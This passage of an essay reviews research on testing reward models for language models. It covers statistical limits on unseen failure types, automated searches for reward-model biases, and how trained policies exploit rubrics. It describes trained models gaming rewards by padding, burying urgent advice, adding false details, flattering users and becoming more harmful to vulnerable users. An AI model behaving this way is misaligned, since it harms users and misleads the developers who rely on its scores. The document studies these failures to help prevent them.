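If the categories were a random sample, ordinary statistics would limit how many others the scorer could fail. Suppose it fails a share $p$ of all the categories that matter. The chance of drawing 22 at random and finding no failures is $(1-p)^{22}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/22} \approx 0.127$$

The scorer could therefore fail up to about 13% of categories without the result being surprising. Dividing 3 by the number of categories gives a quick approximation of 13.6%. Kaur credits the formal treatment of such bounds to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Reducing the bound to 5% would take 59 categories without a failure, and reducing it to 1% would take 299.

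Adding more edits in each category doesn't reduce this bound, because the sample for any claim about other kinds of defect is still 22 categories. With 100 edits in each category, a tester has 2,200 results, and dividing 3 by 2,200 gives 0.14%, but that is an upper bound only on how often the scorer misses defects of the same 22 kinds.

The larger problem is that nobody draws the categories at random, because no complete list exists. People choose defects that they have seen before, can describe in an instruction and can check afterwards. Developers know about the same defects and may have trained the scorer to penalise them. The tests therefore favour categories that the scorer handles well, and the true share of failures could be far above 13%. Some testers instead look for weaknesses, which would make their categories harder than average. The calculation does not apply in either case.

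It is also unclear what counts as one category. A false date and a false name could be two categories or two examples of factual error, and splitting them would lower the bound without adding evidence.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, sample real use, so they don't need a complete list. They estimate the chance that the next output will contain a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. The classic estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. Many kinds seen only once suggest that there are more to find. If 1,000 conversations reveal 15 kinds of failure that occur once each, the chance that the next one reveals a new kind is about 1.5%.

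Developers tend to check their estimate of the chance of a new kind of failure repeatedly and stop when they like the answer, which invalidates an ordinary confidence bound. Li and colleagues' bound remains valid whenever a developer stops. They tried it on records of people working with coding agents. A language model described the failures in these records, and a program grouped them into 538 categories. On average, it took 3,045 sessions for the bound on the chance of a new kind of failure to fall below 10%.

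A tester could apply this to a scorer by sampling real responses, finding the pairs that it ranks wrongly and recording the reason for each mistake. The tester doesn't need a list of failures in advance and can name new kinds as they appear, but somebody has to notice them. Li and colleagues allow a cheap automated labeller to do most of the checking only if every true failure has some chance of a reliable second check. If the reviewers never think about people outside the conversation, they will not count leaks, and the bound will be too low.

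The estimate also depends on how often failures occur, not how severe they are. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations hardly affects the estimate, even if it seriously harms someone.

### Estimating what two teams missed

Testers can estimate the total number of failures with capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate the size of an animal population. Ecologists catch some animals, mark and release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

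Suppose one team finds 30 failures in a scorer, another finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The first team found 12 of the second team's 20 failures, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all failures, then the total is

$$\frac{30 \times 20}{12} = 50$$

Together, the teams found 30 + 20 − 12 = 38 different failures, which leaves 12 unfound.

This assumes that a failure one team finds is no easier than average for the other team to find. But both teams are likely to find the obvious failures and miss the obscure ones. The table shows how 120 failures could produce the same counts.

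| Failures | Number that exist | First team finds | Second team finds | Expected on both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 20 | 15 | 15 | 11.25 |
| Obscure | 100 | 15 | 5 | 0.75 |
| All | 120 | 30 | 20 | 12 |

The teams work independently within each row, yet the formula still gives 50, and the number of unfound failures is 82 instead of 12. Failures that neither team could ever find make the estimate worse, because the teams' counts would be the same whether there were ten of them or a thousand.

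Testers often miss the same failures. Two teams may both write prompts in English, use the same language model to make the edits and read the same earlier papers. A better second team would work in another language or include people whom chatbots have harmed. But the teams shouldn't divide the work, because if one looks only for leaks and the other only for factual errors, their lists will barely overlap and the formula will greatly overestimate how many failures neither team found.

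*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses a related method, which counts how many things a search has found once and how many it has found twice to estimate how many it has missed. According to the paper, this estimate tends to be too low and covers only what that search could eventually find. Testers can therefore treat a large estimate as a warning, though they can take only weak reassurance from a small one.

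### Planted faults in software

Software developers have long used planted faults to judge how good their tests are. In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of a program, each with a small change, such as a plus sign replaced by a minus sign. Developers run their tests on these copies, called mutants, and count how many the tests detect. Some mutants behave like the original, so no test can detect them. In a test of a scorer, an edited response is like a mutant, and an edit that doesn't make the response worse is like a mutant that behaves like the original.

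*What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (2021) traces mutation testing to the 1970s and describes the two hypotheses behind it. The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers write nearly correct code, so small changes to code resemble their real mistakes. The coupling effect hypothesis is that tests that detect simple faults will also detect most of the complicated ones. If both hold, a test suite that detects these small changes should also detect real faults.

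The evidence mostly supports using mutants in place of real faults, but it is mixed. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) summarises earlier comparisons, the first of which found that mutants and real faults produced similar errors. A later one concluded that carefully selected mutants indicate well whether tests will detect real faults. But Patterson and colleagues, who compared methods for deciding which tests to run first, concluded that mutants may be a poor substitute for real faults. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) considers mutants valid in many settings, but warns that the standard changes may include too many simple arithmetic and logical faults and too few faults in algorithm design.

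There was less evidence for programs that use deep learning, the technology behind language models. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that nobody had systematically studied whether mutants represent real faults in these programs. Real faults are hard to collect, and researchers who tried earlier could reproduce only 52% of the faults in curated datasets.

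Edited responses have a similar bias towards simple faults, because it is much easier to change 796 to 797 or "left" to "right" than to edit a response so that every sentence is defensible but the advice as a whole steers a user towards a bad decision. The competent programmer hypothesis is also doubtful here, because a language model can produce a response that is wrong throughout, with no correct version close to it.

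Testers can check whether planted defects are good substitutes for natural ones of the same kind. They could collect real responses in which people found a leak, plant similar leaks in other responses, and test ten scorers on both sets. If the scorers that miss planted leaks also miss natural ones, the planted leaks are useful for comparing scorers. Results on the two sets might differ because a planted error can contradict the text around it, as many of the broken steps in the mathematical solutions did.

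Even a perfect match would apply only to the kinds of defect somebody had already collected. Mutation testing, which makes small changes to existing code, has the same limit. Removing a safety check can reveal that no test depends on it, but mutation testing can't reveal that the programmers forgot to write a check they needed.

### Searching without a fixed list

One reply to the argument is to have a program look for failures that no one has listed. Wang and colleagues built a search that proposes its own attributes:

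1. Several language models answer prompts on a topic, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. Another language model reads the answers and scores, and suggests attributes that are more common in the high-scoring answers.
3. A rewriter makes two versions of each answer, one with the suggested attribute and one without.
4. The reward model scores both versions, and a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chooses between them.
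5. The search keeps the attributes that the reward model likes most and the judge likes least, asks for variations on them, and repeats the test.

The researchers ran this on 20 topics, using the Skywork reward model that then ranked first on RewardBench 2. After further checks, they had 17 candidates from seven topics. On new prompts, ten of these had a statistically significant effect on both the reward model and the judge.

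One discovery was that the reward model preferred three spaces between words. It began with an answer that happened to contain a typo, which prompted the suggestion "minor spelling or typographical errors". The reward model penalised those, and penalised repeated words even more, but the next variation, extra spaces between words, raised the score by 0.91. The preference also appeared in many, but not all, other conversational topics. A tester listing qualities to test would probably not have thought of this one.

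Another candidate, an uncited quotation from a named official, led the researchers to test a broader attribute. They used questions about events that never happened and added subtly false details to the answers. These details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred the answers containing them only 15.6% of the time. A search can therefore begin with a narrow oddity and help people find a more serious fault, although here the researchers wrote the broader description themselves.

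To see what the search might miss, Wang and colleagues planted three preferences in a reward model: for opening with a word such as "Sure", for section headings and for lists. They then checked whether the second step suggested the right attribute. It often did, even when random noise in the scores mostly hid the preference. The number of sampled answers with the attribute mattered more, and the search did best when many had it and many did not.

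Rare defects are therefore easy to miss. If hardly any sampled answer contains a private address, the language model will probably not suggest testing for leaks. Later variations might still reach such defects, as they reached triple spaces, but the recall check covered only the first suggestions. The check was also small, with ten runs for each condition.

People already knew how to describe the three planted preferences, as they do most failures that researchers use to check a search. *UNMASK* (2026), which looks for misleading patterns in datasets, recovered several known biases from the RewardBench 2 data without being told to look for them. In the safety section, for example, apologetic refusals were strongly associated with the preferred response. Success on known biases is encouraging, but it predicts success on unknown ones only if they are about as easy to find. The third premise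 therefore applies to the search as well as the scorer.

The rule for selecting attributes creates another gap. An attribute counts as a bias only if adding it raises the reward model's score and the judge prefers the response without it. If leaks don't change the reward model's score, the search would discard them even if the judge strongly preferred responses without them. A tester could change the rule to keep any attribute that the judge penalises and the reward model doesn't, but this would still miss defects that neither penalises.

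Wang and colleagues say that they probably missed some of the reward model's biases, but probably none that are obvious and widespread. The recall check supports both statements for biases that raise the score.

He et al. also use a language model, RewardExplainer, to describe preferences in free text. It reads two responses that a reward model has scored and suggests behaviours that could explain the difference in score. They accept a suggestion if the score changes as expected both when they add the behaviour and when they remove it. They then train RewardExplainer to make more suggestions like those that passed.

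For the reward model FsfairX, the best trained explainer's suggestions passed both checks 48.4% of the time, compared with 35.6% for GPT-4o without this training and 21.1% for a method that chose from a fixed list of attributes. Open-ended descriptions therefore captured this model's preferences better than the fixed list, although more than half of the best explainer's suggestions failed at least one check.

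He and colleagues used 50 pairs scored by another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, to identify six ways a response might gain an undeserved advantage. Some were familiar, such as padding and polished language, but adding precise statements of uncertainty was less obvious. In their example, a response about a model's expected accuracy gains the phrase "with roughly 80–90% confidence", although nothing in the prompt supports that figure.

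The researchers then added these behaviours to rejected responses and retrained the reward model on them. Its score on a benchmark of such tricks rose from 70.2% to 78.7%, compared with 76.2% after training on the same amount of general data. The discovered behaviours therefore helped, but general data produced more than two-thirds of the same improvement. RewardExplainer also starts from differences between two existing responses, so it cannot identify a defect that neither response contains.

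### Letting the reward model guide the search

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, search for responses that a reward model scores wrongly, without describing any attribute. To find a good response with an undeservedly low score, they start with a language model trained to write responses that people prefer. At each step, the model generates several likely next words or parts of words, and the search picks one that the reward model scores low, while favoring fluent text. This repeats until the response is complete.

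The search for a bad response with a high score uses a language model trained on switched preferences to suggest words, then picks those that the reward model scores high. A response counts as a failure if it is good but scores below the original rejected response, or bad but scores above the original preferred one. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 check whether the new responses are good or bad.

This method found more good responses with low scores than random changes or edits based on a list of attributes. It had no clear advantage in finding bad responses with high scores, which matter most to someone worried that a reward model fails to penalize flaws.

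Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that their method finds examples of failures but not the reasons for them, and that it can't generate every possible failure. Somebody still has to read the examples and work out what they have in common. The method also depends on the original comparisons to define a bad response. If the responses in each pair never differed in whether they leaked an address, switching the preferences would not teach a language model to leak addresses. The checkers might object to a leak if one appeared, but nothing would steer the search toward producing one.

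Retraining on the discovered failures did help with some problems that had not been specified in the search. Pathmanathan and Huang added about 10% to the training data, then tested the reward model on padded responses and on harmful words that were capitalised, repeated or misspelled. In the version published in 2026, they report that robustness improved by 35–45% on average, although the reward model handled capitalised words slightly worse. Accuracy on unchanged pairs from one dataset fell only from 63.3% to 62.7%.

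### Training on named qualities

Another reply is that, although the list is incomplete, a reward model trained on enough named qualities will learn to handle the others. The best evidence for this comes from Crome, the training method of Srivastava and colleagues. A language model identifies qualities that matter for each question, such as accuracy and relevance, then rewrites a response to be better or worse in one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

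Crome also includes tied pairs, which the researchers make by attaching two responses to an unrelated question and labeling them equally good. Since neither response answers the new question, the reward model should learn to ignore whatever differences remain, such as length and style, without anyone having to name them.

The researchers tested reward models trained with Crome on reWordBench, which changes the wording or presentation of examples in ways that shouldn't affect which response is better. Its 23 changes include paraphrases, odd punctuation and irrelevant text or code. In one setting, Crome did better than earlier training methods on 21 of them, although its training had not explicitly included any. When a weaker language model named the qualities and wrote the edits, Crome did better on 18.

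Crome therefore transfers to attributes not named in its training, but a reward model should ignore those attributes, whereas the argument from unnamed qualities concerns ones it should penalise. A reward model could learn that punctuation is irrelevant without learning anything about bystanders. Pairs labelled "tie" also contributed to the success, since every version of Crome that included them did better than one trained only on the named qualities.

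Safety results come closer to what we want to know. With the same base model and setting, Crome was 87.1% accurate on RewardBench's safety section, compared with 74.7% for an earlier method. But this may not test unnamed harms, because a language model that names qualities for each question could easily name harmlessness when the question is about something dangerous. Crome also scored about 3 points lower than the earlier method on the section with difficult chat questions in two of the six comparisons.

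The tied pairs could even weaken the penalty for some harms. When two responses are attached to an unrelated question, their accuracy and relevance to the original question no longer matter, but a leaked address is still harmful. If only one response contains the address, the "tie" label trains the reward model not to penalize the leak. Such pairs are probably rare, and the higher safety scores suggest that any general damage is small, but a tester should check for it directly.

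Srivastava and colleagues leave open whether Crome works on irrelevant features very unlike any in its training. Whether it works on unnamed harms is even more open, because they did not design their experiments to answer that question.

### Keeping some categories out of training

A developer can check for this kind of transfer by training a reward model on some categories of defect and testing it on others. For example, the developer might train the model on edits that introduce false names, rude remarks and leaked addresses, then test it on edits that endanger a neighbour. If the model penalises those as well, it has learned something beyond the categories in its training data.

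Once a category is part of the training, it can't show how the reward model handles categories it wasn't trained on. A reward model that has seen thousands of leaked addresses may have learned to look for street names. Passing a test on leaked addresses then shows that the training worked for leaked addresses, but it is little evidence about leaked diagnoses. Kaur makes a similar distinction between a system that has the property under test and one that has learned to pass the test.

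The withheld categories also have to differ enough from the rest. Training on false dates and testing on false names would show only that learning transfers between similar errors. It is better to withhold a whole family of categories, such as every kind of privacy leak, and to check the training data for examples of that family labeled as something else.

A withheld category stops being a fair test once developers use it to choose between models, even if they never train on it. If they try 20 versions of a reward model and keep the one that does best on a withheld category such as harm to neighbours, its result on that category will tend to be too favourable. They need another set of categories for the final test, preferably one that a separate team writes after training is finished.

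Withholding categories at random also makes the earlier calculation valid. Suppose testers compile 200 categories, randomly withhold 22 and train on the other 178. If the reward model passes all 22, the 13% bound applies to new categories that these testers would have put on their list, but not to those they would never have thought of.

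## Whether a reward model that passes will also train a model well

A policy trained on a reward model's score may not avoid the defects the model was tested on, even if the model passes on every withheld category. Passing means that the score drops whenever a tester inserts a defect into a response, such as a leaked address or advice that endangers a neighbour. This test compares two copies of one response, while training compares everything the policy can write.

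### From a lower score to better behaviour

In reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift, a standard formula gives the ideal result of training. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, write it as

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{start}}$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ are the probabilities of response $y$ to prompt $x$ before and after training, $R$ is the score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drift. If a leak lowers the score by 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.25, training divides the odds of writing the leaking copy rather than the original by $e^2$, or about 7.4. A policy that could write only those two responses would leak less.

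Real policies can write many others, so the developer's expectation also depends on these conditions:

- The penalty persists in responses unlike the ones in the test.
- The defect does not bring a gain that outweighs the penalty.
- The penalty survives when several attributes change together.
- The defects that the policy produces resemble the ones the tester inserted.

The incomplete-proxy argument concerned qualities that a score leaves out. These conditions can fail even for a quality that the score includes.

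### A leak that pays for itself

Suppose a reward model gives a response two points times its helpfulness, which runs from 0 to 1, and subtracts one point for a leak:

$$R = 2H - L$$

A tester inserts private details into 100 responses. Each detail adds 0.1 to helpfulness, so the score changes by 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 every time, and the detection rate is 100%.

Suppose that during training, a user asks for help getting back in touch with an old classmate. One reply suggests writing to the school's alumni office. Its helpfulness is 0.4, so it scores 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. Another reply gives the classmate's home address. Its helpfulness is 0.95, so it scores 2 × 0.95 − 1 = 0.9 after losing 1 for the leak. Best-of-N sampling would choose the leaking reply. In reinforcement learning with a $\beta$ of 0.1, the odds of the model giving that reply rather than the clean one would rise by a factor of about 2.7.

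An exchange-rate test would show that an extra 0.5 of helpfulness offsets one leak. The ordinary test did not show this because the leaks in it were of little use, whereas training favours the leaks that help most.

A third reply with no leak and a helpfulness of 0.9 would score 1.8 and beat both. Training will therefore keep favoring leaks only if the policy can't easily get the same benefit another way. That is plausible for a home address, which may be what the user wants, but less so for a false date.

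Gaebler and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in trained models. Their reward is a weighted sum of scores on rubric items. They raised the weight on helpfulness and left the other weights unchanged, so any penalty for harm stayed the same. They used requests for which the more helpful of two known answers was also the less safe one. All three of their language models became more helpful and more harmful, even on categories of harmful request that were not in the training data.

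### Training on checklists

Some developers now train on rubrics written for each prompt. A judge decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model this way on medical and science questions. Three leading language models then compared its medical answers from before and after training. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when not given it.

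| Quality rated without the rubric | Change after training, on a 7-point scale |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues point to the rubrics, rather than poor judging, to explain most of this, because the judge used in training agreed with the three reference models on about 92% of criteria. In the rubrics, 90.2% of the weight rewarded a response for containing something, and only 8.6% went to checking facts or penalising unwanted content. The trained model met 42.5% of the criteria for including something, up from 27.6%, while its success on the other criteria fell slightly. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, because they did not change the rubrics and train again.

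*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports an experiment that did change the reward. The researchers trained a small model on medical rubrics and measured its "appropriateness", which is how well its answers met physician-written criteria not used in training. The score on rubrics like those used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

Before training, the researchers had edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed:

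| Edit | Average change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 |
| Paraphrase the answer | about +1 |

Deleting the key recommendation lowers the reward, so a tester who looked only at the direction of the change would pass the reward model. But an answer that loses the recommendation and gains one name scores 6.4 points higher. If we treat the paraphrase as a control edit and subtract its effect, the deletion lowers the reward by about 1.9 points and the name raises it by about 6.3, more than three times as much. A tester could find this bad incentive before any training, but only by comparing the sizes of the changes.

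The researchers then kept the wording of every criterion but changed how the reward combined them. They sorted the criteria into groups and gave credit for a group only if the answer met all of its criteria. Appropriateness after training was 34.9 instead of 26.0, which recovers about a third of the loss. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but left appropriateness at 27.1. Adding up separate criteria was therefore part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation may account for some of the remaining two-thirds of the loss, but some trading between criteria was also still possible because the reward added the groups together.

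The trained model also made its answers worse in a way that the deletion edit did not imitate. Its answers were four times as long, and it could place a recommendation far into the text instead of omitting it. In one emergency, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. A reward model might heavily penalise a missing referral but still give full credit to one that appears so late that a frightened reader never reaches it.

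### Two defects that hide each other

Suppose a correct answer says to take 500 mg of a medicine, which is one tablet. A tester changes the dose in one copy of the answer, the number of tablets in a second, and both in a third. The scores below are invented.

| | "one tablet" | "ten tablets" |
|---|---|---|
| "500 mg" | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| "5,000 mg" | 2.4 | 3.0 |

Changing the dose alone lowers the score by 0.6, and changing the tablets alone lowers it by 0.5. If these effects added up, the copy with both changes would score 1.9. It scores 3.0, the same as the correct answer, because this reward model penalises only the contradiction. Ten tablets of 500 mg do make 5,000 mg, so the most dangerous version is also consistent. The difference from the sum is the interaction between the two edits:

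$$R_{\text{both}} - R_{\text{dose}} - R_{\text{tablets}} + R_{\text{original}} = 3.0 - 2.4 - 2.5 + 3.0 = 1.1$$

A language model that gets the dose wrong will probably also get the number of tablets wrong to match, so its response would resemble the third copy. The results on the two single edits would therefore give the tester false confidence.

RATE assumes that the effects of side changes add up, but here the effects of two defects do not. Testing combinations of defects would address this, but 22 kinds of defect make 231 pairs and 1,540 sets of three. A tester can start with the defects that tend to occur together in the policy's own responses.

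Grouping criteria deliberately makes them interact, because an answer gets a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. If a group is worth six points, an answer that meets all the criteria loses six points for its first defect and nothing for a second. A test that inserts one defect at a time into good answers would therefore find a large penalty for each, but a weak policy gains nothing by correcting one defect while another remains. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives the general rule that, if answers meet each criterion independently of the others, the expected gain from meeting one is proportional to the chance of meeting all the others in its group. With three other criteria, each met half the time, the expected gain is an eighth of the group's weight.

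### Responses the tester never saw

An average effect describes the responses that the tester edited, but training can lead a policy to write very different ones. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) acknowledge a similar limit in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. They trained 11 language models in three simulated settings, using a judge's prediction of user satisfaction as the reward. Some users were looking for a reason to do something harmful, such as taking up smoking to stay thin.

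Eshuijs and colleagues then used regression to estimate which features of a response had earned reward. In the two settings involving personal advice, asking the user a question raised the reward, while referring the user to a professional lowered it. The researchers say that these coefficients describe what the judge rewarded among responses their models generated, not how it would weigh features in all possible responses. An effect measured with edits has the same limit. If a leak lowers the reward by 0.5 in polite, ordinary replies, it may lower the reward by less in the long, confident replies that a policy writes after 300 steps of training.

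The experiment also shows that the same reward can train different models differently. One setting had the chatbot act as a life coach and included three chat models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters. At the start of training, none of the three encouraged harmful behaviour more in vulnerable users than in other users. The two larger models remained much safer than smaller models from the same family. The 4-billion-parameter model stayed safe for about half of the training, then became more harmful than those smaller models.

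In this setting, responses could earn a high reward by harmful or safe means. Which of these a model learned depended partly on its earlier safety training, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour the model already sometimes produces. Samples taken before reinforcement learning did not predict the outcome, so testers who edit only those samples could miss a problem that appears later.

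### Corrections that move the problem

A developer who finds a fault will usually try to correct it and run the test again. In a study of biases in reward models, Fein and colleagues warned that correcting one attribute can redirect a bias instead of removing it. They cited work by Lamparth and colleagues, which has several authors in common with their own paper.

In that work, the researchers trained a language model with three billion parameters on the scores of one of the Skywork-Reward-V2 models. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words). The table compares the results with no penalty and with the 8-point penalty.

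| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia | 56% | 41% |

A test of length alone would count this as a success. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change during training, so the penalty caused the change. It probably raised confidence by discouraging hedges. The largest penalty subtracts 0.8 points for a ten-token hedge, and reward models already tend to give hedged answers lower scores. Shorter answers also leave less room for reasoning, which may explain part of the lost accuracy. Scores on a multiple-choice exam did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly.

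Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can reliably reveal this kind of failure. They construct four cases that differ only in the starting policy. The reward model, correction and test responses are the same in all four, so every test score is too. After ideal training, one policy improves without shifting in any other attribute, another improves but shifts, a third shifts without improving, and the last gets worse without shifting. Knowing the true quality of every test response would not help, because the outcome depends on what the starting policy tends to write, and the test set does not contain that information.

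The proof shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common. But the researchers surveyed 30 published corrections, and none came with the evidence needed to rule out redirection. Twelve reported that the trained policy had improved but didn't report what happened to a stated list of other attributes.

Gaebler and colleagues had a better result when they corrected an incentive for sycophancy. They had asked each of three language models to rank responses using Anthropic's published principles for Claude. From each model's rankings, they then fitted weights to the 89 of 329 rubric items that varied enough to matter. The principles discourage sycophancy, but its weight was positive for Gemma, near zero for the second model and negative for the third.

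They replaced these weights with penalties of increasing size and trained each model again. In all three models, the gap between the ratings of writing the user claimed to like and writing the user claimed to dislike shrank substantially. It also shrank for arguments, although the training had used only poems and mathematical solutions. Some gap remained, in part because the grader made mistakes. If the grader gives the more sycophantic response the lower sycophancy score, even a large penalty can favour that response.

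This is good evidence that changing what a score penalises can change what a trained model does. However, Gaebler and colleagues used a mild form of training. For each prompt, they picked the highest-scoring response from a fixed pool and trained the model to imitate it, so the model could not search for new ways to score well, as it could in the length experiment. They caution that stronger optimisation may shift pressure onto behaviours that the rubric omits.

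### Scoring errors that do little damage

A failed test can also make a reward model look more dangerous than it is. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse how reinforcement learning changes the probability of each response. In their simplest case, training pushes response $y$ up or down in proportion to

$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(R(y) - \bar{R}\bigr)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is its current probability and $\bar{R}$ is the policy's average score for that prompt. Suppose the average is 2.0, and a poor response that leaks an address has a probability of 0.1. It deserves a score of 0.5, but the reward model ignores the leak and gives it 1.5. The push is 0.1 × (−0.5) = −0.05 instead of −0.15. The response becomes less likely in both cases, only more slowly with the error. An insertion test would still record a missed leak.

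An error also matters little when the policy hardly ever writes the response, because the response's probability multiplies the push. This protection weakens as training continues. In the proof, the guarantee holds through longer training only if the response is exponentially rarer at the start. That fits the 4-billion-parameter life coach, which changed course only halfway through training.

Some reward model errors even help training. Shang and colleagues simulate a policy with one excellent response worth 1, a mediocre one worth 0.8 and several bad ones worth −1. If the mediocre response starts out much more likely than the excellent one, an accurate reward concentrates the policy on the mediocre response, where it can stall for an arbitrarily long time. If the mediocre response is wrongly scored −1, the policy moves directly to the excellent one. A tester counting false alarms would still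 record this error as a fault.

Shang and colleagues turn this analysis into a measure called harm-aware accuracy. An ordinary benchmark counts a success when the preferred response scores above all the others. Harm-aware accuracy also counts a success when every worse response scores below the policy's average:

$$\max_k R(y_k^-) < \max\{R(y^+),\ \bar{R}\}$$

Here $y^+$ is the preferred response and each $y_k^-$ is a worse one. If the preferred response scores 1.0 and a worse one scores 1.4, that counts as a mistake under ordinary accuracy. Under harm-aware accuracy, it counts as a mistake if the policy's average score is 1.2, but not if the average is 2.0. The same reward model can therefore have a different harm-aware accuracy for each policy.

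To test how well harm-aware accuracy predicts training results, the researchers trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. Harm-aware accuracy was usually better than ordinary accuracy at predicting which reward model would produce the largest improvement, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The researchers used scores from another reward model, ArmoRM, as a substitute for true quality, so some of the mismatch between accuracy and improvement may come from ArmoRM's errors. They found similar patterns when they measured quality with a different reward model or a GPT judge.

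For privacy, average improvement is also the wrong standard on its own, because a rare but serious leak hardly changes it.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives another example of a warning that did not come true. Adding correct but unrequested material raised the reward by 22.7 points in medicine and 18.9 in writing, which suggests a strong incentive to pad in both. After training, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine but rose by 16.0 in writing. The researchers do not know why, but suggest that a model trained on writing may work the extra material into the text instead of appending it.

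### Tests closer to training

Testers can make the test more like training by editing responses from the policy the developer intends to train. In support of this, Shang and colleagues found that accuracy on examples from the training data predicted the outcome of training markedly better than accuracy on RewardBench 2 did. The policy's responses also show what its defects usually look like, and testers can remove natural leaks from some responses and insert leaks into others.

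The tester should then repeat the edits on fresh samples during training, in case the penalty shrinks as the responses change. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and measured the share that all three reference models rejected. With a weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% over the medical training, while with a stronger one it stayed between 15% and 21%.

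On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The training judge's score was still rising near the end, so it gave no sign of the decline. Checks also need to start early, because in a repeat of the experiment with summed medical criteria, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps.

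Running three leading models as references at every check is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a cheaper signal. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its instructions, and the signal is the gap between the probabilities it assigns to those responses with and without the rubric. The gap narrows as the policy learns to write such responses without the rubric. It was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the reference models' scores peaked.

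Before a full training run, a tester can sample many responses to each prompt and read the ones with the highest scores. This makes rare leaks easier to find if the reward model favors them. If 1% of a policy's responses contain a leak and the reward model always ranks those first, the highest-scoring of 64 responses will contain a leak about 47% of the time (1 − 0.99⁶⁴). If the reward model discourages leaks, they should be rarer among the highest-scoring responses than among the rest.

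Lamparth and colleagues recommend this kind of selection or a short run of reinforcement learning, with at least two unrelated starting policies. They also suggest tracking length, confidence and sycophancy as well as the attribute the developer set out to correct. *PoEM* (2026) describes a possible shortcut that estimates the result of training on a new reward by combining existing policies, using a small set of sampled responses.

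These measurements can detect only the faults on the list, but someone who reads the winning responses may also notice others, such as urgent advice buried near the end.
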